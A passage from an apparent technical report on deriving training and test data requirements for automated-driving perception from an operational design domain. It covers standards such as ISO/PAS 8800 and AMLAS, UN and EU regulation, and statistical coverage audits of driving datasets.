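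Two simple experiments could distinguish between these explanations without new images. A developer could blur the close crops until they contained no more detail than crops from 40 m, then pass them through the existing autoencoder. If the errors fell to the level usual at 40 m, detail would be the more likely cause. The developer could also crop the legs out of images of distant pedestrians and check whether the errors rose.

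To test the effect of the training data, the developer would need to repeat the retraining experiment described earlier for object detectors, this time training the outlier detector on more close images, and then compare the errors for pedestrians and cylinders within 10 m. If the errors for pedestrians fell well below those for cylinders, the shortage of close images would be the best explanation for the failure. According to RISE, the published software includes commands for generating data and training the outlier detector, so other researchers with access to the simulator could try this.

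In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson present the system as a basis for further research on testing and verification. Henriksson moved on to a different monitor and real street images in the Cityscapes study described earlier. He concludes that OOD methods that work on small images often need significant tuning for realistic uses, and that developers have to repeat the tuning for each new version of the network. For SMIRK, that would mean rechecking the error threshold of 0.004 and the 10 m limit after every change to the autoencoder or its training data.

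## Turning the operational design domain into data requirements

SMIRK's training data passed its checks even though it had few close-range images, because the data requirement started at 10 m and set no minimum count. Developers can avoid this by deriving each data requirement from the ODD in steps. They describe the ODD, list its attributes with their ranges, and decide what the perception system must detect within those ranges. From this, they work out what the dataset must contain and what evidence will show that it does. The example here is an invented driverless shuttle that drives through a pedestrianised town centre at up to 30 km/h.

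### What an ODD taxonomy covers

An ODD taxonomy is a checklist of conditions for describing an ODD. BSI, the British standards body, published one as PAS 1883 in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both divide the conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The six-layer model, which German researchers developed to describe test scenarios, has separate layers for the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages from traffic lights.

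| Attribute | Range for the shuttle | Part of the taxonomies? |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Paved pedestrian streets | Yes |
| Shuttle speed | 0–30 km/h | Yes |
| Weather and light | Dry or light rain, daylight or streetlights | Yes |
| Road users | Adults, children, wheelchair users, workers, cyclists | Yes, in broad types |
| Distance from the shuttle | 0–60 m | No |
| Height in the image | From about 25 pixels to taller than the image | No |
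| Share of the body in view | 50–100% | No |

The last three rows describe how an object appears to a sensor, while the taxonomies describe the vehicle's surroundings. A recording in which every pedestrian was 40 m away could satisfy all the other rows. The six-layer model comes closest to filling this gap, because a scenario can specify each moving object's position, which a developer can use to calculate its distance. Size in the image also depends on the camera, and occlusion depends on what stands between the object and the sensor.

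Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify data content down to the level of pixels, because the possible combinations are practically infinite. They recommend using the ODD to plan where and when to record, and relying on varied real-world recordings to capture details the requirements leave out. The requirements should still include distance, because it has a large effect on detection and is easy to measure.

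### From missed stop signs to missed frames

The next step is to decide how reliably the perception system must detect an object. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a camera-based stop sign detector.

Hawkins describes the detector's inputs by the ODD, structured as in ISO 34503, and by the format of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution. Developers add detail to both as they learn which features affect the detector, and this detail can include distance and occlusion.

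The safety requirement starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Suppose, for illustration, that it may miss one and passes 500 over that distance. Its probability of missing any given sign can then be at most 0.2%. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine how far away it must detect the sign. The camera's frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames it must detect the sign in.

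Hawkins ends up requiring the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m, place them within 1.2 m of their true position, and avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames would mean one every ten seconds, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

The 95% requirement pools the frames from all signs, so a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty completely. With 500 signs per 1,000 miles, that would be 25 missed signs instead of one. If the car approaches at constant speed, a detector could also meet the requirement while failing in the last 4 m of every 80 m approach, since those 4 m contain 5% of the frames. That hardly matters for a stop sign, because the car should have started braking long before. But a requirement for pedestrians with the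 same wording would allow the failure in the opening example.

### What the shuttle has to detect

Suppose the shuttle's brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after a person comes into view, and the shuttle then slows at 5 m/s².

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.4 m | 0.8 m | 2.2 m |
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 3.1 m | 5.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 11.1 m |

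At 30 km/h the shuttle can't stop for someone who steps out from behind a kiosk 10 m ahead, so it has to slow down wherever people could do that. More training data wouldn't change this. We can also use the table to divide the first 10 m into three ranges. Detection within 2 m matters most when the shuttle moves off from a stop with people standing in front of it. Detection from 2 to 6 m determines whether the shuttle can stop from speeds of up to about 20 km/h, and detection from 6 to 10 m does the same for speeds of up to about 28 km/h.

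The acceptable miss rate depends on how often people come near the shuttle. Suppose 20 people an hour come within 10 m of the front bumper and close to the shuttle's path. A camera system that missed 1% of them would miss one person every five hours. That is too often for a driverless vehicle, so the shuttle needs a second channel, such as a lidar that stops it for any obstacle. If the lidar also missed 1%, and its misses were unrelated to the camera's, both would miss the same person about once every 500 hours. The misses may well be related, though, because a small child right in front of the bumper is hard for both sensors to detect.

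If the developers decide that 99% is enough for the camera system, given the lidar, they could write the safety requirement like this:

> When a person is within 10 m of the front bumper and no more than 1.5 m to the side of the shuttle's path, with at least half of their body in view, the camera system shall report that person to the planner within 0.3 seconds in at least 99% of encounters. The requirement applies to the output after any OOD monitor. It applies separately to adults in ordinary clothes, children, people using wheelchairs or other mobility aids, and workers in high-visibility clothing, by day and after dark.

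The 0.3 seconds leave 0.2 seconds for the planner and the brakes. The requirement counts encounters, so averaging over thousands of frames can't hide one person whom the system never detects. It also covers the output after the monitor and treats workers separately, so a system that rejected workers as often as SMIRK rejected its construction worker would probably fail. The requirement doesn't cover a child who is mostly hidden behind a bin, so the shuttle would have to drive more slowly in places where that could happen.

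### A minimum count for 0 to 10 m

Requirements for the test data are easier to set, because the sample size can be calculated. As with the monitor thresholds discussed earlier, showing a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 independent people and no misses. Even a system that detects 99.5% of people has only a 22% chance of passing this test, and one that detects 99.9% has a 74% chance. Allowing one miss raises the number of people to 473. Developers have to choose between these plans before they see the results, because otherwise they could keep adding people until the system passed.

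The four groups and two lighting conditions make eight slices, so the test needs 8 × 299 = 2,392 people. Dividing the first 10 m into three bands doesn't triple this number, because one person walking up to the shuttle can appear in all three.

No formula gives the number of people needed for training. The developers can start with a guess and use the retraining experiment described earlier to find where performance within 10 m stops improving. The data requirement would therefore contain some provisional numbers:

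> The training data shall show at least 1,000 different adults in ordinary clothes within 10 m of the front bumper, and at least 300 different people from each of the other three groups. The test data shall show at least 299 different people from each of the four groups by day and at least 299 after dark. No person in the test data shall appear in the training data. Each person shall appear in at least one labelled frame in each of the bands 0–2 m, 2–6 m and 6–10 m.

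Ordinary driving won't record enough of these people in a reasonable time. If 1% of the 20 people an hour use a wheelchair or another mobility aid, the shuttle meets one every five hours. Meeting the required 898 would take about 4,500 hours, even if nobody appeared twice. The developers will have to invite volunteers and record them, preferably at several sites and with their own clothes and wheelchairs, so that the recordings still capture the unlisted details that Abrecht and colleagues want.

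The last step is the evidence that an auditor can check.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The data contain enough people | A saved database query that lists each person, distance band and recording |
| Nobody counts twice | A manual comparison of people recorded at the same site |
| Labels and distances are accurate | A second annotator's labels for a random sample, with lidar distances |
| The training counts are high enough | Detection rates within 10 m after training on smaller counts |
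| The system meets the safety requirement | Results for each of the eight slices, after the monitor |

If the fourth check shows that performance is still improving at 300 wheelchair users, the developers have to raise that number, even though the dataset met the original requirement.

### The four AMLAS criteria

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. Its six stages cover the scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment of a model. In the data stage, developers write and justify requirements under four headings.

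Data are relevant if they match the conditions and sensors of the finished system. For the shuttle, this means recording with its own camera at its own mounting height. Recordings from a car's camera may show plenty of pedestrians, but a person 2 m away looks different from another height or through another lens.

The data are complete if they cover the full range of conditions and the important combinations of them. The shuttle's requirement therefore includes wheelchair users within 2 m after dark. Otherwise the dataset might contain no examples of that combination, just as the invented dataset described earlier had no close cyclists.

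Balance concerns the proportions of different cases in the data, which need not match those on the road. Abrecht and colleagues point out that safety engineering measures risk by both the frequency and the severity of an event, while ordinary training accounts only for how often it appears in the data. Developers can therefore give severe cases a larger share of the data. At their real share of 1%, people with mobility aids would make up 19 of the shuttle's 1,900 training pedestrians, but the requirement raises that to 300, or 16%. As with resampling, this can increase false reports of the rare group, so the developers should record the change and check for these errors.

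Accuracy concerns the labels. Within 10 m, it includes the labelled distance to each person, because an error of half a metre can move a person from one distance band to the next. It also includes the rule for labelling people cut off by the edge of the image.

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS and wrote requirements under all four headings. Doing so made them consider completeness, but the method gave them no way to know that completeness below 10 m would matter or how many images would be enough.

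### Analysing how a dataset could cause harm

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a dataset life cycle and then covers safety analysis, requirements, design and implementation, in that order. The order makes sense because developers have to know how a dataset could lead to a dangerous error before they can write a requirement that prevents it. Safety analysis takes up about six pages, twice as many as requirements development.

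Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues apply this approach at the chip company Qualcomm in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). They divide the dataset's life cycle into collection, annotation, curation (choosing and organising the data) and maintenance. A developer can ask what could go wrong at each stage, as in this example for the shuttle.

| Stage | Possible fault | Possible effect | Data requirement |
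|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Recording starts only when the shuttle moves | The monitor rejects people standing in front of the stationary shuttle | Record at stops as well |
| Annotation | Annotators skip people whom the edge of the image cuts off | The detector learns to treat a torso at close range as background | Label every visible part of a person within 10 m |
| Curation | The same person appears in training and test data | Test results look too good | Assign each person to only one set |
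| Maintenance | A hire company brings electric scooters to the town | The detector misses their riders or gives them the wrong class | Repeat the count of road users every six months |

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires each refined safety requirement to trace to either a system requirement or a possible cause of error, such as one of these faults. Developers must also report any part of the input space where the system doesn't meet its requirements, so that the team responsible for the whole vehicle can respond. If the shuttle's monitor were unreliable within 10 m, as SMIRK's was, the vehicle team might lower the speed near people or rely on the lidar at that range.

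Abbaspour and colleagues divide dataset requirements into two kinds. Annotation requirements include the minimum number of unique objects and the labels for occlusion. Environment requirements specify how much data to collect in different countries, weather, light and types of road. The shuttle's count needs both, because 300 wheelchair users could all be recorded in daylight, and 100 hours of data collected after dark could include no wheelchair users.

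Data collection can be treated as a planning problem in which a developer tries to cover the required combinations of conditions while driving as few kilometres as possible. After deployment, collection continues through a "data flywheel", in which software flags wrong predictions from vehicles on the road, annotators relabel them, and engineers retrain the model. This works only for errors that are flagged. If the camera and the lidar both miss a child who then steps out of the way, the recording may contain nothing that draws attention to her.

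Abbaspour and colleagues also observe that research has done little to turn the desired properties of datasets into measurable limits. ISO/PAS 8800 gives no details of specific AI methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to justify numbers like 299 or 1,000 themselves.

### Tracing data to the ODD and back

Once a dataset has thousands of recordings, a developer needs a way to find which of them support which part of the ODD. Rabe's 2026 doctoral research plan, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a formal method for this.

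Rabe models the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle's possible motion, the other moving objects and the surroundings, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light. An object's motion includes the region it may occupy relative to the vehicle, so distance is part of the ODD. Logical rules remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway.

The method has five steps:

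1. Describe the ODD in ordinary language.
2. Break the description down into dimensions, such as weather and road type.
3. Write the ODD formally as a set of scenarios.
4. Check which of the dimensions an existing dataset covers.
5. Remove data that the ODD doesn't need and record data for the gaps.

Rabe calls the recordings that show a scenario its support. Mapping each scenario to its support lets developers check whether every scenario has some support, whether it has enough, and whether the support is distributed to represent the ODD without bias. For the shuttle, "a wheelchair user within 2 m after dark" would be one scenario, and an empty list of recordings would reveal the gap.

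Developers can also follow the links from each recording back to its scenario. A recording that matches no scenario was either made outside the ODD or shows something the ODD description left out. If the town centre's recordings include delivery robots, for example, the developers should add the robots to the description rather than delete the recordings as irrelevant.

The mapping depends on information that a dataset may not have, such as the light level in lux or, for objects labelled with 2D bounding boxes, the distance. The number of scenarios also grows quickly as dimensions are added. A developer still has to choose the dimensions and their ranges, so the method would not have revealed SMIRK's gap below 10 m.

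Rabe expects the method to shrink datasets substantially without reducing performance, but the planned tests on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes have not yet been done. Removing data requires particular care because motorway recordings could still help the detector learn what isn't a pedestrian, even if the shuttle's ODD excludes motorways.

### What the law requires

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They belong to separate international agreements, of 1958 and 1998 (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation No. 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, because it will count as adopted only after a six-month period, unless more than a fifth of the parties object in that time (United Nations, notice of 30 July 2026).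 UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate for the rules to take effect, about a month after the forum adopted them.

The rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management, monitor their vehicles in service, report on their performance and present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The drafting group's co-chair said the texts rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

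A dataset audit would be useful evidence in such a safety case, but there's no sign that a minimum count is required. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists topics in the accompanying guidance, including ODDs, simulation, safety cases and monitoring. Training data isn't listed, although a short summary could omit a provision on it. The guidance may also change before March 2027, when it could be adopted according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

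More specific rules on data could come from a separate UN group on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group was proposed in 2025 on the grounds that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in June 2026 and asked for another year to finish its own document. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover the data life cycle. The system would regulate how manufacturers organise their work but set no technical limits, so manufacturers would probably still choose their own minimum counts.

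The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex) cover safety management, traffic scenarios and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking, which, like the shuttle, has a top speed of 30 km/h and must detect people at very close range.

Before a parked car may start, it must detect the "smallest relevant object" placed around it. It must also stop for that object in up to eight positions along its path, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. These tests cover close range, but they're weak evidence of reliability. If misses were independent, a system that detected the object only 90% of the time would still have a 43% chance of passing once at all eight positions. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the rules define as the smallest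 vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Unless the approval authority requires further tests, a system that can't detect a crouching toddler might never be tested with one.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, which is close to the AMLAS criteria. These duties don't apply directly to vehicles under EU type-approval law, but the Act requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

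## Measuring whether a dataset covers the domain

An auditor compares a dataset with the ODD to check whether it is representative and complete. A dataset is representative if each condition makes up about the same share of the data as of real driving in the ODD. It is complete if every relevant condition, or combination of conditions, appears often enough. If 1% of the people near the driverless shuttle use wheelchairs, a dataset with 10 wheelchair users among 1,000 people is representative in that respect, but it is still incomplete if none of the ten comes within 2 m of the shuttle after dark.

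### Comparing proportions

The chi-squared test compares the number of objects in each category with the number expected from the ODD:

χ² = sum over all categories of (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose the shuttle's developers expect 700 of 1,000 people by day, 100 at dusk and 200 after dark, but the dataset has 760, 90 and 150. Then χ² is 3,600/700 + 100/100 + 2,500/200, or 18.6. With three categories, χ² exceeds 5.99 by chance only 5% of the time, so the dataset fails the test. A dataset of 100 people with the same percentages would have a χ² of 1.9 and pass, so a pass may only mean that the dataset is small.

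The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits continuous quantities such as distance. For every distance, it compares the share of people in the data who are nearer than that with the expected share, then takes the largest difference. For 1,000 independent people, a difference above about 1.36/√1,000, or 4.3 percentage points, is significant at the 5% level.

Very large datasets cause the opposite problem, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, found with 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data. One variable, the time until two aircraft are closest, was almost perfectly uniform, as the researchers expected. The chi-squared test still rejected it, because with so many rows even negligible differences are statistically significant. They therefore switched to two measures of how large the difference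 is:

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence = sum of P × ln(P/Q)

Cramér's V = √(χ²/n),

where *P* is the expected share of a category, *Q* its observed share and *n* the number of samples. They rate a KL divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one below 0.15 as good. For V, the limits are 0.10 and 0.20. These are their own guidelines, and the aviation regulator sets no thresholds.

None of these measures is very good at showing that a small category has too few examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people across five distance bands, and 10 of them should be within 2 m. The table shows the value of each measure if the dataset has nobody or only one person in that band and everyone else follows the expected proportions.

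| Measure | Nobody within 2 m | One person within 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, limit 4.3 points | 1.0, pass | 0.9, pass |
| Chi-squared, limit 9.49 | 10.1, fail | 8.2, pass |
| KL divergence | 0.08, good | 0.01, excellent |
| Cramér's V | 0.10, good | 0.09, excellent |
| Distance bands with at least one person | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The KL figure for a dataset with nobody within 2 m uses Stefani and colleagues' rule of giving an empty category a share of one in a million. A dataset with a single person within 2 m passes every test here. The tests can find large imbalances, such as too little night driving, but an auditor needs a minimum count for rare situations that matter for safety.

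### Counting combinations

To check completeness, an auditor divides the ODD into cells, each a combination of one value from every attribute, and counts the objects in each. The number of cells soon becomes too large to fill, so software testers often count pairs or triples of values instead. The measure is called *t*-way combinatorial coverage, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

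coverage = combinations of *t* values that appear in the data / all valid combinations of *t* values.

Four invented recordings show how much this can leave out.

| Recording | Person | Distance | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | Near | Day |
| 2 | Adult | Far | Night |
| 3 | Child | Near | Night |
| 4 | Child | Far | Day |

All 12 possible pairs appear, so 2-way coverage is 100%. But only four of the eight possible triples appear. For example, the data have no child near the vehicle by day and no adult near it at night.

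Counting pairs of attribute values makes test planning much more manageable. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, by Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch, uses ten attributes, including time of day, fog, clothing contrast and road surface, to describe a child crossing at a junction. These gave 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after the team ruled out wet or icy roads without reflections. Their software covered every valid pair with 21 test scenes and every triple with 73. Eight existing scenes covered 175 of the 321 pairs, or 54.5%.

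Random selection was less efficient. In repeated trials, 21 randomly chosen scenes missed about 28 pairs on average, and 50 scenes still missed about three. Scenes recorded during ordinary driving are likely to miss more pairs, because some values occur far less often than others.

The method comes from conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found over 90% of failures. One test of a faulty combination usually reveals the fault in such software, but a detector may find one wheelchair user at night and miss the next, so a single image per pair is weak evidence. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) acknowledges that early coverage measures recorded only whether a combination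 was present, although how often it appears affects what a model learns.

The same counts can compare two datasets. Set-difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other, such as combinations in the test data that are absent from the training data. Lanus and Freeman describe a model for finding aircraft in satellite images that performed worse when it was trained on Southern California and tested on Northern California, but not the other way round. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs.

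An auditor also has to choose which attributes to count, because irrelevant ones can make coverage look better or worse than it is. Lanus and Freeman suggest leaving one combination out of the training data, retraining the model with everything else unchanged, and testing it on data with and without that combination. On another set of satellite images, the time of day affected both precision and recall, the season affected only recall, and the maximum camera tilt affected neither. This test takes a lot of compute because each combination needs its own training run.

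### Passing one check and failing the other

A dataset can match the target share for each driving condition and still contain almost no examples of some combinations. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes recordings that follow a target mix based on real driving, with about 4% from rural roads, 9% from night driving and 5% from roads with snow or ice. If these conditions were independent, only about 0.018% of the data, or two scenes in 10,000, would show a rural road with snow or ice at night.

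The aviation data show the reverse. For the height difference between two aircraft, 90% of the bins contained data, but the KL divergence was 1.04, far above the 0.50 at which Stefani and colleagues consider the claim of representativeness at risk. The data clustered within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in either direction. The target may be the problem, because the simulations were of near-collisions, which should involve small height differences.

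For a safety audit, it can be inefficient to match the proportions of people on the road. If 1% of people use wheelchairs, a proportional test set needs 30,000 people to include 300 wheelchair users. Developers can include a larger share of wheelchair users and still estimate the overall miss rate by weighting each group's miss rate by its share on the road. If the system misses 0.2% of other people and 3% of wheelchair users, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 3%, or about 0.23%. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the unweighted average would be 1.6%, which overstates the miss rate on the road.

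Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first and completeness second, and start again whenever they add data. They argue that correcting the proportions changes which combinations are present, which would invalidate an earlier completeness check. But adding data for a missing combination also changes the proportions, so a developer who deliberately adds rare cases could have to repeat both checks many times unless the target allows for those cases. It seems simpler to set two targets, one for the proportions expected on the road and one for the minimum count of each combination.

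### How many objects a cell needs

The minimum count depends on the miss rate that the developer wants to rule out. If a detector misses a share *p* of objects, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding all of *n* independent ones. Setting that chance to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3. No misses in *n* objects therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 objects (299 by the exact formula, as in the shuttle's requirement), and showing one below 0.1% takes 3,000.

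Suppose an ODD has ten object classes, five distance bands, four kinds of weather, three light levels and three levels of occlusion. That makes 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 cells. With 300 objects per cell, the test data need 540,000 different objects. DrivIng's 12,048 tracks would be enough for at most 40 cells.

| Requirement: 300 objects for every | Number of combinations | Objects needed |
|---|---|---|
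| Single value | 25 | at least 3,000 |
| Pair of values | 233 | at least 15,000 |
| Triple of values | 1,031 | at least 60,000 |
| Full cell | 1,800 | 540,000 |

The first three rows need fewer objects because each object counts towards several combinations, but their results are less specific. A detector that finds 300 cyclists after dark has a low miss rate for the mix of distances and weather in that sample, but the sample may contain no cyclist within 10 m in rain.

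Even 540,000 objects aren't enough to support a claim about all the cells together. If the true miss rate were 1% everywhere, about 90 of the 1,800 cells would show no misses by luck. To be 95% confident about every cell at once, a developer could limit the chance of a false pass in each cell to 0.05/1,800, which takes 1,044 objects per cell, or about 1.9 million in total. With 300 objects per cell, even a detector that misses 0.1% of objects would fail in about a quarter of the cells, as in the shuttle's test.

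Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, conclude that measuring a false negative rate over all possible real-world situations is infeasible. A developer has to decide which cells matter most. Within 10 m, for example, the weather may have little effect on the image, and combining all four kinds of weather would cut the cells in that band from 360 to 90. But the developer should test that assumption before combining them.

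### Correcting for repeated frames

The 3/n rule counts independent objects, and consecutive frames of one person are far from independent. If *m* frames of an object have the same correlation ρ between every two results, they carry as much information about the average miss rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent frames. With 100 frames and a correlation of 0.9, this is 100/90.1, or about 1.1. Recording the person for longer barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/0.9. Three people with 100 frames each provide 300 boxes but count as only 3.3 independent ones, which is nowhere near enough to show a miss rate below 1%.

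| Correlation between frames | 100 frames count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 |

A developer can estimate the correlation from how the detector's misses cluster. If a test has no misses, the developer can't make this estimate, so the cautious choice is to count each object only once per cell. The same pedestrian can still count in several distance bands, as in the shuttle's test.

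Different objects are also not always independent samples. Thirty people recorded on one street on the same wet evening share lamps and reflections, so an auditor should check how many places and days contribute to a cell. Repeated frames, such as those from a car waiting at a crossing, also distort the chi-squared and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests.

### An audit by braking distance

In the 2023 workshop paper *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz audited six public datasets for use in adaptive cruise control. They used the time to collision with a stationary obstacle to calculate how far away a car must detect it to stop in time. With braking at 7 m/s² and no reaction delay, this distance is 14 m at 50 km/h, 55 m at 100 km/h and 93 m at 130 km/h. They counted the labelled objects beyond the motorway stopping distance and measured how unevenly the objects' distances were spread,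 with 0 meaning perfectly even.

| Dataset | Pedestrians beyond 93 m | Vehicles beyond 93 m | Unevenness, pedestrians | Unevenness, vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft Level 5 | 55 | 1,574 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| nuScenes | 6 | 2,464 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A2D2 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Waymo Open | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ONCE | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Diviš and colleagues concluded that none of the datasets has enough distant objects for safe motorway driving. They are probably right, and their limit is lenient, since a one-second reaction delay would add 36 m at 130 km/h. Waymo's zeros are due to its equipment, because its lidar data stop at 75 m.

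The unevenness scores are harder to use. An even spread of distances, which Diviš and colleagues recommend for training and validation data, neither reflects what a car meets on the road nor measures risk. The scores therefore describe the datasets but don't show whether the datasets represent an ODD. The audit also covers only part of the data, including 2,686 of the roughly 220,000 pedestrian labels in nuScenes.

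The audit reports no separate counts within 10 m. Diviš and colleagues also propose averaging a detector's precision over subsets of objects, one for each driving speed. In their example, the motorway subset contains only objects beyond the 93 m braking distance. If the other subsets follow the same pattern, none of them includes people within 14 m of the car, so failing to detect those people would not affect the score.

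Automatic checks found overlapping boxes, boxes of implausible size and near-identical images from traffic jams and junctions. The paper gives the share of static data in nuScenes as 2.3% in one place and 9.55% in another, so anyone correcting for repeated frames would need to count them again.

### An audit by map

In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) looked for gaps in urban data for automated lorries and trams. They used the GPS positions of existing recordings to look up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. This let them count features that nobody had labelled in the datasets.

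Researchers found four roundabouts in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from a lorry. A map of the area within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt had 33 roundabouts and 49 tram crossings open to lorries, as well as some junctions where both roads are about 2.5 m wide, roughly the width of a lorry.

The comparison shows that Darmstadt is a good place to record roundabouts, but not how many examples a lorry's perception system needs. Kroth and colleagues also give no counts of tram crossings or narrow junctions in the existing datasets. Their method works best for things that stay in place. They report that datasets rarely label roadworks and at best describe the weather in general terms. Weather models can estimate the conditions afterwards, but the estimate may differ from what the car's cameras recorded.

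### An audit by traffic pattern

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) compared simulated traffic from CARLA with real traffic from Argoverse 2. They turned each scene into a graph whose points are road users and whose links show who is following, beside or facing whom. They then searched each graph for 18 patterns, such as one car following another, or the car ahead leaving the lane at a junction (a cut-out).

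| Pattern | Argoverse 2, 17,000 scenes | CARLA, 2,050 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at a junction | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at a junction | 8.2% | 0.3% |

In CARLA, 0.3% is only about six scenes. Some gaps appeared only within a pattern, so counting patterns alone would have missed them. For example, vehicles in the next lane often drove at 12 to 15 m/s in Argoverse but rarely did in CARLA.

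The results describe the script that generated the traffic, not the simulator, which can produce other scenes. The 18 patterns covered 62% of the points in the graphs, so a large share of road users fitted none of them. The paper also reports how often patterns occur together, but it uses names such as "merging" that aren't in its list of 18, so readers can't check those figures against the list. Argoverse is only a stand-in for an ODD, and comparing the two datasets can't reveal a situation that both lack. The comparison also looks at how traffic is arranged, which affects planning more directly than it affects whether a camera detects a child.

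### Missing labels and unknown proportions

An auditor can count only labeled attributes. Most datasets have no label for whether a pedestrian wears a high-visibility jacket, so auditing clothing requires adding labels first. Software can add some of these labels. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses large pre-trained models to label attributes in images from datasets such as Cityscapes and BDD100K, and it corrects for errors in those labels when searching for subsets of the data where a model performs poorly.

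Without such a correction, labelling errors can make an almost empty cell look full. Suppose 20 of 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the software recognises 18 of them but also labels 1% of the other pedestrians as wheelchair users. It reports about 118 wheelchair users, of whom about 100 are not. A person should therefore check the images behind the count for any rare category.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) reduces the human labelling needed for dangerous traffic situations. People label a small number of scenes, a vision-language model learns from them and labels many more, and a small network learns to predict those labels from features the car's perception system has already calculated. The network's accuracy depends on the vision-language model's labels. The scenes for human labelling come from moments when sensor data indicated an interesting event, such as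 hard braking. Like the data flywheel described earlier, the method can therefore overlook people the car never detected.

The true proportions needed to judge representativeness may also be unknown. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking them from real-world data if possible, and otherwise from representative simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, and recording the source. They used expert judgement and engineering assumptions for their own example. The shuttle's developers could count people in the town centre for a few weeks, though they would need to repeat the count in other seasons. If they took the proportions from the dataset itself, the dataset would pass automatically because it would be compared with itself.

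An empty cell isn't always a fault either. In *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026), some combinations of bird species and features were missing from a photo collection, possibly because no such birds exist. The auditor has to remove impossible combinations from the total and give a written reason, since it is easy to call a combination impossible when it is only hard to record.

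### Coverage and performance

A well-filled cell shows that the examples exist, but the detector may still not have learned from them, for example because its anchors are too small for close pedestrians. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage for machine learning depends heavily on the dataset.

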